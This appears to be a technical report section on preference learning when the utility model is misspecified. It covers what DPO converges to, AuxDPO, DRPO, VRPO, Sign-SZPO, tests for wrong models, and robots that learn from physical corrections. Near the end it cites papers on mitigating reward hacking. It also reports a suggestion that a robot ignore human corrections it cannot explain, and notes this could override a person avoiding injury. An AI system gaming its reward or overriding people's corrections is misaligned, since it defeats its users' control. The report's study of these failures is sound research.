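If the policy can only reweight replies by $e^{w^\top\phi/\tau}$, its implicit utility is $w^\top\phi$ minus a constant. DPO is then the same logistic regression on feature differences as before, with the policy's features in place of the reward model's. A nonlinear utility or a missing feature distorts the weights in the same way.

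### What DPO converges to

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that with unlimited answers DPO minimizes

$$\sum_{x,A,B}n_{x,A,B}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\sigma\big(U^*(x,A)-U^*(x,B)\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,A)-r_\theta(x,B)\big)\Big),$$

where $n_{x,A,B}$ is the number of times users compared that pair. This is the projection that Pukdee and colleagues found for Bradley–Terry fits, restricted to the utilities that the policy class can represent. If the true utility is outside that set, the result depends on how often each pair appears.

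Their example has three replies with true utilities of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter and gives the replies with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, starting from $\theta=0$. With $w=\tau\theta$, the implicit utilities are $w$, $-w$ and 0, up to a constant. Matching the true difference in utility between the first and third replies requires $w=1$, between the first and second $w=-0.5$, and between the second and third $w=-2$. The table shows what DPO learns from two mixes of these comparisons when $\tau=1$.

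| Comparisons in the data | Fitted $w$ | Probability of the best reply | Average true utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| none (starting policy) | 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
| all three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 48% | 2.17 |
| 90% first against third, 5% each of the others | 0.60 | 16% | 1.87 |

In the last row, DPO makes the best reply less likely, favours the second-best reply and lowers the average utility below its starting value. More data or a better optimizer would not help, since the calculation assumes unlimited answers and an exact fit. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction when more than about 65% of the comparisons are between the first reply and the third.

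The failure requires some pairs of replies to be compared much more often than others. The starting policy gives the three replies equally often, so if it produced both replies in each comparison, the pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve the policy. Gopalan and colleagues draw replies this way in their general set-up, but in their example they choose freely how often each pair appears. Such uneven data is plausible when the replies come from other models or when someone picks the pairs by hand.

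A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how much it helps to draw both replies from the reference policy. When utility differences are small and the KL penalty is strong, the DPO fit becomes a least-squares problem with the solution

$$\theta-\theta_0\approx\frac1\tau\,F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^*(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\big],\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}^\top\big],$$

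where $\theta_0$ are the starting parameters and the averages run over the reference policy's replies. Gopalan and colleagues derive the same step for two-stage training with an accurate utility. In this setting, then, a limited policy class makes DPO no worse than two-stage training.

The agreement breaks down when utility differences are large, because the logistic curve flattens. A reply that leads by 9 or 10 is preferred hardly more often than one that leads by 4. Suppose three equally likely replies have utilities of 10, 1 and 0, and the policy's single feature takes the values 1, −4 and 3. A small positive weight would raise the average utility, but DPO produces a negative weight even if all pairs are equally common.

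### Adding an offset for each reply

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. Near the starting policy, two different utilities can lead two-stage training to the same policy. This happens when their difference $\delta$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\big]=0,$$

again averaging over the reference policy's replies. AuxDPO adds an offset $\delta(x,y)$ to each reply's implicit utility and fits the offsets together with the policy, subject to this condition. The offsets account for the part of the answers that the policy class cannot express, so that part no longer distorts the policy.

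In the three-reply example, the condition requires the first two replies to have the same offset. Offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 with $w=-0.5$ give utilities of 1, 2 and 0, which reproduce every comparison exactly, so the mix of questions makes no difference. Gopalan and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited answers and a strong enough KL penalty, AuxDPO comes as close as desired to the policy that two-stage training would find with the true utility.

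The theory is harder to apply to large models. A data set of $n$ pairs has $2n$ offsets, one for each reply, and the condition gives one equation per trainable parameter. When there are more parameters than replies, the only solution is usually to set all the offsets to zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. The implementation for large models, which the proof does not cover, therefore enforces the condition only approximately, one batch at a time, and keeps the offsets from vanishing.

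AuxDPO nevertheless did better than DPO in experiments. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, and tested it on the exam questions in MMLU-Pro. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. In biology, DPO lowered the score from 55.9% to 52.4%, while AuxDPO raised it to 75.1%. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO scored 46.6% overall and AuxDPO scored 52.0%, a smaller gap.

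On one MMLU-Pro test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, IPO, another direct method, gained slightly more than AuxDPO. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when the researchers trained only the last block of the network or a small add-on to it, where a limited policy class should matter most. These tests measure correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the policy scores on the utility behind the comparisons.

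### When the utility class or the policy class is too small

Two-stage training has a separate class of utility models, which can also be too small. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare direct and two-stage training with unlimited data and exact optimization in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They draw the preference pairs from the reference policy and judge each trained policy by its true utility minus the KL penalty.

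| What the classes contain | Which method does better |
|---|---|
| the true utility and the best policy | both find the best policy |
| the true utility, but not the best policy | two-stage training does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| the best policy, but not the true utility | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| neither, and the two classes represent the same utilities | they do equally well |
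| neither, and one class can represent more utilities than the other | either can win |

When only the policy class is too small, two-stage training can learn the true utility and then find the best policy in that class. In the three-reply example with $\tau=1$, that policy has an average utility of 2.42, compared with 2.17 for DPO even when all pairs are equally common. DPO has the advantage when only the utility class is too small, because the best policy's implicit utility reproduces the users' answers exactly.

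The fourth row applies to the linear models in this report. If the two classes represent the same utilities, both methods fit the same projection, and the second stage of RLHF then returns the same policy as DPO. A developer therefore gains nothing by replacing a linear utility with a policy built on the same features.

Online DPO, which asks users about replies from the current policy during training, can do better than both in this case. In the example of the cook's refrigerator, suppose the program's temperature settings vary around an average of 3 °C with a variance of 1, and training can shift the average but not the spread. Let the cook's utility be $-c(x-5)^2$, with $c$ small enough for the least-squares approximation to hold, and let $\tau=c$. The program learns a slope of $4c$ from comparisons of settings around 3 °C. Both methods then shift the average to 7 °C, which is as far from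 her favourite temperature of 5 °C as the original average was.

If the program keeps asking about its current settings and adjusts the weight in small steps, the slope falls as the average rises. It settles at about 4.3 degrees, which is the best such a policy can do given the penalty. The improvement comes from the new comparisons, which a two-stage program could also collect and use to refit its utility.

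Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, can still do worse than two-stage training when the policy class is too small but the reward class is not. This can happen even with pairs chosen to make DPO's objective match the true objective.

They tested their predictions with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and treated an existing reward model as the true utility. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and used the exact utility, two-stage training did better than online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but let the learned utility adjust only the last block and the output layer, online DPO did better. Online DPO also did better when they restricted both the policy and the learned utility, which they attribute to the weakness of the learned utility. When they restricted neither, two-stage training gained a clear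 advantage as they scaled up the utilities. This fits their theory, in which online DPO departs further from the true objective when utility differences are large.

### Why a policy has more to learn

Developers often use a smaller network for the utility than for the policy. InstructGPT, for example, had a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. By the table, this might seem to favour DPO, but the policy's task is also harder. A utility model scores a finished reply, whereas a policy writes one token at a time and has to take into account what may follow. For each token, the best policy needs the value

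$$q^*(\text{token})=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{next}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,q^*(\text{next})/\tau}\Big],$$

which equals the true utility at the last token.

Suppose one opening word leads to endings worth 0 or 2 with equal probability under the reference policy, while another always leads to endings worth 1. With $\tau=1$, the first opening has value 1.43 and the second has value 1. The policy therefore has to learn both what the user wants and how the reference policy tends to continue each opening.

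Shi and colleagues prove that this can make DPO need more data even when both models are correct. In their two-token task, only $k$ of $d$ features matter for the first token. With $n$ comparisons, a utility model that uses this sparsity can reduce its squared error to about $(k\log d)/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds about $d^2$. They cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of the features matter in a real reward model. With 5% of the 12,288 features in GPT-3's last layer, $k\log d$ is a little under half of $d$, so the utility model would need about half as much data as DPO for the same error, ignoring constants.

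The faster rate requires capping the number of nonzero weights directly, which generally makes the estimate hard to compute. A more practical method has an error bound of about $\sqrt{(k\log d)/n}$. At the sample sizes where the limit on DPO applies, this bound is larger than $d/n$, so the theorem doesn't show that the practical method has an advantage over DPO. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, however, a separately trained GPT-2 utility model did better than DPO's implicit utility as the data became scarcer.

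### What the same answers cannot reveal

The methods below make weaker assumptions than DPO or two-stage training and protect against some errors, but none of them recovers information that is absent from the comparisons. For example, the college students' answers still do not show how strongly the low-income students prefer the reply about the grant.

### Allowing any response curve

Kallus keeps DPO's implicit utility but does not assume the answers follow a logistic curve. In his semiparametric preference optimization, the probability of preferring $A$ to $B$ is $\Phi(r^*(x,A)-r^*(x,B))$, where $r^*$ is the true utility and $\Phi$ is an unknown cumulative distribution function. He assumes the policy class contains the best policy within a fixed divergence from the reference policy. That policy's log-probability ratios to the reference policy then give $r^*$ up to a scale factor and a constant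 for each prompt. The answers depend on a single index, as in the slope-consistency results, but the features need not be Gaussian because the method does not fit a wrong curve to the data.

If the response curve can take any shape, the fitted model might attribute curvature in the utility to the response curve. Comparisons among three or more replies can prevent this. The utility gap between the first and third replies must equal the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third. If a function $m$ converts fitted gaps into true ones, then $m(a+b)=m(a)+m(b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two smaller fitted gaps. When the replies provide a rich enough range of gaps, the only increasing functions with this property multiply every gap by the same constant.

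This still leaves the scale unknown, so Kallus fixes the policy's average divergence from the reference instead of the penalty $\tau$. A wrong scale then doesn't affect the policy. He proves that the policy's error is at most a constant times the error in the index after the best rescaling, provided the comparisons cover the replies that the reference policy can give. He proposes three algorithms. The first estimates the response curve along with the policy, the second uses a separate estimate of the curve, and the third uses rankings instead of estimating the curve. He tested them on a synthetic problem and on the language model Qwen3 with UltraFeedback.

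The method protects against a wrong response curve but not against a policy class that is too small. In the three-reply example, users prefer the second reply to the first, which requires a negative $w$, and the first to the third, which requires a positive $w$, so no increasing curve can fit both preferences. Kallus also uses the same curve for every prompt, so the model would be wrong if replies were harder to judge for some prompts than for others.

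### Two chances to be right

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, avoid relying on the Bradley–Terry model by changing the objective. Their method, DRPO, maximizes the probability that users prefer the new policy's reply to one from the reference policy. To estimate this probability, it uses a preference model $\hat g(A,B)$, which predicts how often users prefer $A$ to $B$, and an estimate $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the policy that generated the data. For a pair $(Y_1,Y_2)$, with $Z=1$ if the user preferred $Y_1$ and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

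$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,Y_a)\big]+\frac12\left(\frac{\pi(Y_1)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_1)}-\frac{\pi(Y_2)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y_2)}\right)\big(Z-\hat g(Y_1,Y_2)\big).$$

The first part is the preference model's prediction, and the second uses the actual answers to correct it. DRPO averages this over the data.

For example, suppose users prefer $A$ to $B$ 80% of the time, the reference policy gives each reply half the time, and the new policy always gives $A$. Counting a tie as half a win, the new policy's true win rate is 0.65. A preference model that predicts 50% for every pair gives 0.5, but if the reference policy is estimated correctly, the correction adds the missing 0.15. If the preference model is right and the estimated reference policy is wrong, the correction averages zero and the result is again 0.65. If both are wrong, with the preference model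 predicting 50% for every pair and the estimated reference policy giving $A$ 80% of the time, the result is 0.59.

The method is called doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right. In the regret bound, the errors appear as a product,

$$\left\|\frac{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\right\|\;\|\hat g-g^*\|,$$

where $g^*$ is the true preference probability, along with terms for the KL penalty and the limited data. The product is small when both models are approximately right. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the corresponding bound for two-stage training includes the full error in the learned utility, and the one for DPO includes the full error in the reference policy. The analysis requires that the new policy never give a reply more than a fixed number of times as often as the reference policy does. A policy that moves far from the reference makes the estimate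 very noisy, so in practice the program caps the ratios.

Xu and colleagues checked the estimator on generated film reviews, where the true win rate was 0.681. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with an untuned model, or both. With both wrong, the error hardly fell after 800 comparisons. With either one right, the error was much smaller, and with both right, it was close to zero after 1,500 comparisons. On a dialogue task, DRPO won 57% of comparisons against two-stage training with the same reward model. GPT-4o-mini judged these comparisons, so the result does not directly measure what people prefer.

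The policy with the highest win rate may not have the highest utility. Maximising either one gives the same policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy class contains the best policy, which the researchers assume when they bound the loss in utility. Even with a perfect estimate of the win rate, a college chatbot trained to maximise it would choose the essay tips over the grant reply.

An overlapping team uses the same two ingredients to reduce random error. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the simple utility model, or DPO's implicit one, and train a more flexible preference model beside it. Their method, VRPO, minimizes

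$$L_{\text{answers}}(\theta)-L_{\text{predicted, same pairs}}(\theta)+L_{\text{predicted, new pairs}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second uses the flexible model's predictions in place of users' answers on the pairs in the data, and the third does the same on new pairs drawn from the reference policy. If the reference policy is right, the second and third terms cancel on average, so the fit converges to the same pseudo-true weights.

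This helps because, when the model is wrong, different pairs imply different weights. On the refrigerator dial, some pairs imply a weight of 6 and others −6, so the result depends partly on which pairs happen to be in the data. New pairs average out this variation. When the model is correct, all pairs imply the same weights, so the method offers no improvement with large samples.

Ye and colleagues split regret into a part due to the pseudo-true weights and a part due to random error. Their method reduces only the second. If all the questions concerned temperatures below 5 degrees, the program would still turn the dial to 10, but more consistently. Lower variance reduces regret only if expected utility curves downwards around the pseudo-true weights, as one would expect at a maximum. When the model is wrong, the pseudo-true weights need not maximize expected utility.

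On Anthropic's public dialogue data, VRPO's replies beat DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, depending on how randomly the models sampled their replies. VRPO used a different loss function here, but the loss alone does not explain the gain, because DPO with that loss won only 40% to 46% of comparisons against standard DPO. The improvement was modest on a summarization task, where the researchers suspect that their reference policy was wrong. In a test on film reviews, VRPO also beat DPO when VRPO's second model came from DPO's own fitted utility, although the theory predicts similar performance. The gains may therefore come partly from something other than the predicted reduction in variance.

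### Learning only which policy is better

Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO* (2026), do without a utility model, even an implicit one. Their algorithm improves a policy by repeating three steps:

1. Add a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. Let the old and new policies each produce a batch of trajectories, and ask which batch is better on average. Do this $N$ times with new batches.
3. Move the parameters in the direction of the change if the new policy wins a majority, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

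On average, these steps point towards higher expected utility. The user's response curve can be unknown, provided it is smooth and symmetric and the user is always more likely to prefer the better batch. The utility can be any function of the whole trajectory. The result therefore holds even with a missing feature or a nonlinear utility, as long as the user can see what matters to her.

The batches are necessary because users can prefer a policy in most comparisons between single trajectories even when it is worse on average. Suppose a change to the policy raises a trajectory's utility by 1 in 90% of cases and lowers it by 20 in the rest, for an average loss of 1.1. A user who always picks the better option would prefer the new policy in 90% of comparisons between single trajectories, but in only about 11% of comparisons between batches of 50. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not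 judge the average of a large batch accurately, so the batches can't be too big.

They prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary policy, at which no small change to the parameters has a first-order effect on expected utility. Such a policy may be only a local optimum. The bound on the remaining slope is proportional to

$$\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{\frac HT}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right),$$

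up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $H$ the length of a trajectory, $T$ the number of rounds and $\sigma'(0)$ the steepness of the response curve at a tie. The last term reflects the smallest difference between policies that batches of size $D$ can reliably reveal, and $\varepsilon_D$ shrinks at least as fast as about $H/\sqrt D$. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many comparisons in every round, and the factor $\sqrt d$ makes the bound very weak for a language model with billions of parameters.

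Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on standard control tasks, with simulated users who followed a linear response curve. It compared favourably with methods that assume the Bradley–Terry model, and they present the results as a proof of concept. A real user would have to answer new questions throughout training, and would have to start again if the robot's task changed, because the algorithm learns no utility.

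## Detecting a wrong model and acting on it

Zhang and Ying's algorithm avoids the risk of a wrong utility model by not using one, but it needs new answers throughout training. Developers who do use a utility model have to check it against the user's answers. They can look for answers that no set of weights can explain, fitted weights that change when the questions change, and poor predictions on a kind of comparison held out of training.

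### Answers that no weights explain

Let $x_i$ be the features of the option the user preferred in comparison $i$ minus the features of the one she rejected. If she never makes a mistake, a linear model can explain her answers only when some weight vector $w$ satisfies $w^\top x_i>0$ for every $i$. A linear program can check this quickly. If no such $w$ exists, some weighted average of the $x_i$, with nonnegative coefficients, is zero.

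The chatbot user who values the smaller of accuracy and clarity can rule out every linear model with three comparisons. She prefers the balanced answer to each of the other three. Its features are an average of theirs, so the same average of the three feature differences is zero. A linear model that fit her preferences would have to give each difference a positive utility, which is impossible if they average to zero.

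When there are few answers relative to the number of features, finding weights that fit every answer is weak evidence that a linear model is right. If someone answers ten questions about four features by tossing a coin, some weights will fit all ten answers about 25% of the time, according to a formula Thomas Cover published in 1965. If the features are the 12,288 numbers in GPT-3's last layer, some weights will fit any answers to 12,288 questions, as long as the feature differences are linearly independent.

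Real users make mistakes, so a single contradiction doesn't rule out a linear model. A developer can fit the users' answers twice, once with a weighted sum of $k$ features and once with a separate score for each of the $m$ options. If the weighted sum is right, twice the gap between the two log-likelihoods roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-1-k$ degrees of freedom. A much larger gap than this distribution predicts means the weighted sum is wrong. The test can require many answers. If the chatbot user follows the Bradley–Terry model, she prefers the balanced answer to each of the others only 61% of the time. A test at the 5% level then needs about 340 of her answers for an 80% chance of rejecting the linear model.

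Both fits assume the Bradley–Terry model. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of that assumption. The test needs roughly as much data as estimating the scores. But passing it is not evidence that the utility is a weighted sum of features. The preferences of the cook with the refrigerator would pass, because a Bradley–Terry model can give each temperature its own score.

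### Weights that move and predictions that fail

A correct model converges to the same weights whichever questions the program asks, provided they vary every feature. To test this, a developer divides the questions by some property of the options, such as low and high temperatures, and fits each group separately. With estimates $\hat w_1$ and $\hat w_2$ and covariance matrices $V_1$ and $V_2$, the statistic

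$$(\hat w_1-\hat w_2)^\top(V_1+V_2)^{-1}(\hat w_1-\hat w_2)$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom if the model is right. Random halves of the data are no use here, because a wrong model converges to the same pseudo-true weights in both.

In the refrigerator example, the weight is positive for temperatures below 5 degrees and negative above, and noise cannot explain a change of sign. A change of size is more ambiguous. The user whose utility is the square root of distance has a weight of 1 on short questions and 0.5 on long ones. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 360 answers, split evenly between short and long questions, and a user with a linear utility who answers long questions less consistently would produce the same pattern. With several features, the developer can compare ratios of weights, which stay roughly the same when noise increases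 uniformly.

A wrong response curve can also change the ratios, as in the earlier example with yes-or-no questions. The test doesn't detect a missing feature whose relationship to the measured features is the same in every group. For example, if faster motions are equally jerky in both groups, the robot learns the same wrong weight on speed from each.

Another check is to leave every comparison of one kind out of training and then measure how well the model predicts those answers. For example, a refrigerator model trained only on temperatures below 5 degrees gets every pair above 5 wrong. The most useful comparisons to hold out are those between outcomes the policy might choose, such as pairs along the budget line for the chatbot with limited effort.

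Poor coverage can also cause poor predictions. Refitting with the held-out answers included would fix poor coverage, but not a wrong functional form. This check also requires someone to think of the right kind of comparison and be able to produce it. For example, the coffee robot could not have shown fast, smooth motions before the engineer installed the new controller.

### A robot that learns less from what it can't explain

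*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for robots that learn from physical corrections. A person pushes the arm while it moves, and the robot adjusts its feature weights to match the correction. But almost any push changes some feature the robot measures, even if the person was trying to change something else.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to full demonstrations, where it is easier to follow. The robot scores a motion $\xi$ by its cost $\theta^\top\Phi(\xi)$, the negative of a linear utility, and assumes that a person demonstrates $\xi$ with probability

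$$P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top\Phi(\xi')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how rational the person appears. At $\beta=0$ every motion is equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large, the person almost always picks the motion with the lowest cost. Other methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but here the robot infers it together with the weights. The weight vector must have length 1, because doubling it would otherwise have the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

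With three features, the researchers used 19 possible weight vectors, nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 sample motions for the sum. The robot updates the probability of each combination of weights and $\beta$ by Bayes' rule. If the most likely $\beta$ is below a chosen threshold for every weight vector, the robot can report that its model may be wrong. Even if it doesn't, it learns little from such a demonstration, because all weights predict nearly the same behaviour when $\beta$ is near zero.

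This calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it, so for corrections the researchers used an approximation:

1. Work out how the push $u$ changes the planned motion, and how the new motion's features differ from the old one's.
2. Find the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed the features in the same way.
3. Estimate the apparent rationality from the wasted effort:

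$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\big)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push (seven for an arm with seven joints), and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and $\|u\|^2=10$. If the gentlest push has a squared size of 9, $\hat\beta$ is 3.5. If it has a squared size of 1, $\hat\beta$ is only 0.39, because most of the person's effort did nothing to change the features in the robot's model.

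The robot then moves its weights by

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\,p\,\big[\Phi(\xi_{\text{pushed}})-\Phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $p$, between 0 and 1, depends on how likely it is that the push concerned a known feature. The researchers calibrated this probability on pushes whose purpose they knew. With $p=1$ this is the standard update, and with $p=0$ the robot learns nothing from the push.

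Suppose a robot carrying a cup has a model whose only feature is the distance to the table. When someone pushes the arm straight down, $\hat\beta$ is high and the robot learns to stay lower. Turning the cup upright also changes the height slightly. A robot with a fixed $\beta$ interprets this as a correction to height, so its weight on height changes with each push and its path starts to oscillate. A robot that estimates $\beta$ calculates that a much gentler push would have changed the height by the same amount, so it leaves the weight almost unchanged.

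To calibrate and test the estimate, the researchers had 12 people each correct the cup's height, its distance from their body or its orientation. They then varied which features the program's model included. The estimated $\beta$ was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting ($p=0.0017$), and close to zero otherwise.

The main user study also had 12 participants, each of whom used both the standard update and the new one. In two of the four tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot knew the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Participants first saw the robot's default motion and the motion they should teach it, then did a practice round and two recorded rounds. In this study, "regret" means the difference in features between the ideal motion and the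 actual one, not lost utility as in the rest of this report.

When the robot lacked the relevant feature, this difference was significantly smaller with the new update ($p=0.001$). The two methods did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature ($p=0.9991$), although with 12 participants that doesn't prove they are equally good. The analysis appears to treat almost every recorded run as a separate observation, so the evidence is probably weaker than it looks from the small p-values. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new update, but no clear difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted.

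The 2018 paper acknowledges that the method only reduces how much the robot learns from an input its model can't explain. The method doesn't identify the missing feature, so the cup stays tilted, but the robot at least doesn't learn something false about height.

In the 2020 demonstrations, the method failed when a known feature was correlated with the missing one. Participants moved a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies, a distance the robot did not measure. From one starting position, no weights explained the motions, and $\beta$ was correctly low. From another, some motions also stayed away from a laptop, and the robot inferred a high $\beta$ and a large weight on the distance to the laptop from them.

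### Ten orders before acting alone

Milli and colleagues' robot, which can either follow a person's orders or act on what it has learned from them, may do better to obey when features are missing. It therefore needs a way to detect that they are. The rule that Milli and colleagues propose begins with a burn-in period, ten orders in their experiment, during which the robot always obeys. For each of these orders, the program does the following:

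1. Fit weights by maximum likelihood to that order alone.
2. Find the best available action under those weights.
3. Record whether it is the action the person ordered.

If the share of matches is close to 1, the robot switches from obeying to acting on weights fitted to all the orders so far. Otherwise it keeps obeying. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one that always acted on its estimate, and it did equally well when no features were missing.

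The test works because a maximum-likelihood fit to a single order will make that order the best action if any weights can. If some weights do, multiplying them by a large number brings the order's predicted probability as close to 1 as we like. The best fit therefore gives the order a probability above one half, which makes it the top action. The program has to limit the size of the weights, or it would increase them forever. If the fit's top action doesn't match the order, then no weights explain the order. For example, if three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), no weights make the middle action the single best one.

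A Bayesian estimate, such as the posterior mean, also depends on the prior. If the prior strongly favours fast motions and the person orders a slow one, the posterior mean may still favour the fast one. This mismatch comes from the prior and can occur even when the robot has all the right features. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear what simple property could serve as a test for a robot that acts on the posterior mean. But such a robot could run the maximum-likelihood test separately and still act on the posterior mean.

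Noise causes no false alarms in the basic set-up. With ten random actions and ten features, every action is best under some weights, so even random orders would pass the test. But the test also misses many incomplete models. If the robot sees only one of the ten features, two of the ten actions can be best. With two features, an average of about 5.5 can be, and with five, 9.9. With nine features, all ten actions can be best, so the test never detects that one feature is missing. It mainly catches robots that see very few features, which are also the ones that lose most by disobeying.

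The test doesn't work on a single comparison of two options because, unless the options have identical features, there is always a set of weights that favours the one the user picks. A program that learns from pairs has to check several answers together, as in the three-answer example.

### Noise or a missing feature

A low $\beta$ doesn't show whether the user is inconsistent or the model is incomplete. Bobu and colleagues had participants keep a cup close to the table. The robot did measure this, by summing the cup's distance from the table over the whole motion. The best motion by this measure lowers the cup at once and keeps it low, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, although all 12 together indicated the right weights. The researchers also say their method can't distinguish a wrong utility class from a wrong model of how people choose.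 If the utility class is flexible, some weights will nearly always explain a single input, so the robot can also mistake a wrong model for slight noise.

Comparisons have the same problem. If the weights must have length 1, $\beta$ in a linear Bradley–Terry model is the length of the usual fitted weights. A missing feature that is independent of the others shrinks those weights by a common factor, and so do less consistent answers from the user. If we don't know the shape of her response curve, we can't distinguish these two causes by asking each question only once.

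Asking the same question again can distinguish noise from a missing feature, because the missing feature has the same values both times. On pairs that the model predicts are ties, a user who is only noisy will give the same answer twice half the time. If a missing feature adds utility differences with a standard deviation of 2, and she otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model, her two answers will agree about 70% of the time. About 50 such questions, each asked twice, would usually be enough to tell the difference.

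The program should leave time between the repeats in case the user remembers her first answer, and swap the positions of the options in case she favours the left side of the screen. A missing feature that changes between the two sessions, such as whether a child is in the room, looks like noise in the repeats unless someone records it.

If a user's answers are stable but no weights explain them, the cause could also be a nonlinear utility. The program can rule this out with the earlier check on options with identical features. The next table also includes a user who overlooks a feature in the model.

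| Cause | Same question asked again | Options with identical features | Question that names a known feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy user | answers vary | answers vary | little change |
| Missing feature | mostly the same answer | stable preference | little change |
| Nonlinear utility | mostly the same answer | no stable preference | little change |
| Overlooked feature | mostly the same answer | no stable preference | answers may change |

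*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses targeted requests to distinguish an overlooked feature from an unimportant one. Demonstrations alone can't separate the two, because a feature's weight and the person's attention to it affect her behavior only through their product. The method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people keep a feature fairly constant when they attend to it and care about it. It decides what counts as wide by comparing the feature's variance with the variance for simulated robots that do or don't optimize the feature.

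The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. If she now keeps a steady distance from the laptop, she had overlooked it before. If the distance still varies, she probably doesn't care about it.

In a study with a real robot arm, 12 participants gave new demonstrations under three conditions. When the robot named the feature in its request, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot only showed its current behaviour. So watching the robot's mistakes did not help people correct them. The effects are small, and part of the advantage comes from how the program weights the new demonstrations, which is justified only when people have been told what to attend to. The robot also always named the right feature.

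Some methods assume from the start that their utility class is right. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) assumes that some reward in its class matches the user's preferences, and aims to learn it even when some of her answers are false. This is sensible if she sometimes misclicks. But suppose a refrigerator program assumes that her utility is linear and asks mostly about temperatures below 5 degrees. Her few answers about higher temperatures will look false, though they are the only evidence that her utility is curved. Repeating those questions before discounting the answers would show that she means them.

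### Defer, be careful, ask or enlarge the model

When a test indicates that the model may be wrong, the simplest response is to defer to the user, as Milli and colleagues' robot does by continuing to obey. The robot then can't correct the user's mistakes, and it needs someone to give the orders. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working in close collaboration with a person should stop and ask for clarification. For a robot that assists someone nearby, they suggest it may be appropriate to ignore a correction it can't explain and continue with its task. Ignoring a push protects the learned weights but overrides the person, which could be dangerous if she pushed the robot to avoid an injury.

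A system can also keep acting on its utility but rely on it less. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken training updates where the learned reward is likely to be far from the true one. These cases are hard to identify because a wrong model can be confident. After many questions about temperatures below 5 degrees, every plausible weight in the refrigerator model favours 10 degrees. Caution works better when it depends on something outside the model, such as how far an outcome is from the ones the user has judged.

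Asking questions takes the user's time, and the form of the question affects how much physical effort answering requires. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker et al.) compared participants who answered preference questions with a separate group who physically guided a robot arm. The first group rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average and the second at 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for the first group and 24.2 for the second, a difference that could be due to chance. If the program wrongly flags a feature that the person had taught well, it throws away good information and performs worse until new answers replace it.

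Enlarging the model is the only one of these responses that can remove the error. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the existing reward $\hat r$ and adds a correction $g$ learned from preferences, giving the new reward $\hat r+g$. A penalty holds $g$ near zero on pairs that $\hat r$ already ranks correctly. This would suit the refrigerator, where the existing reward ranks temperatures correctly below 5 degrees and needs correcting only above that.

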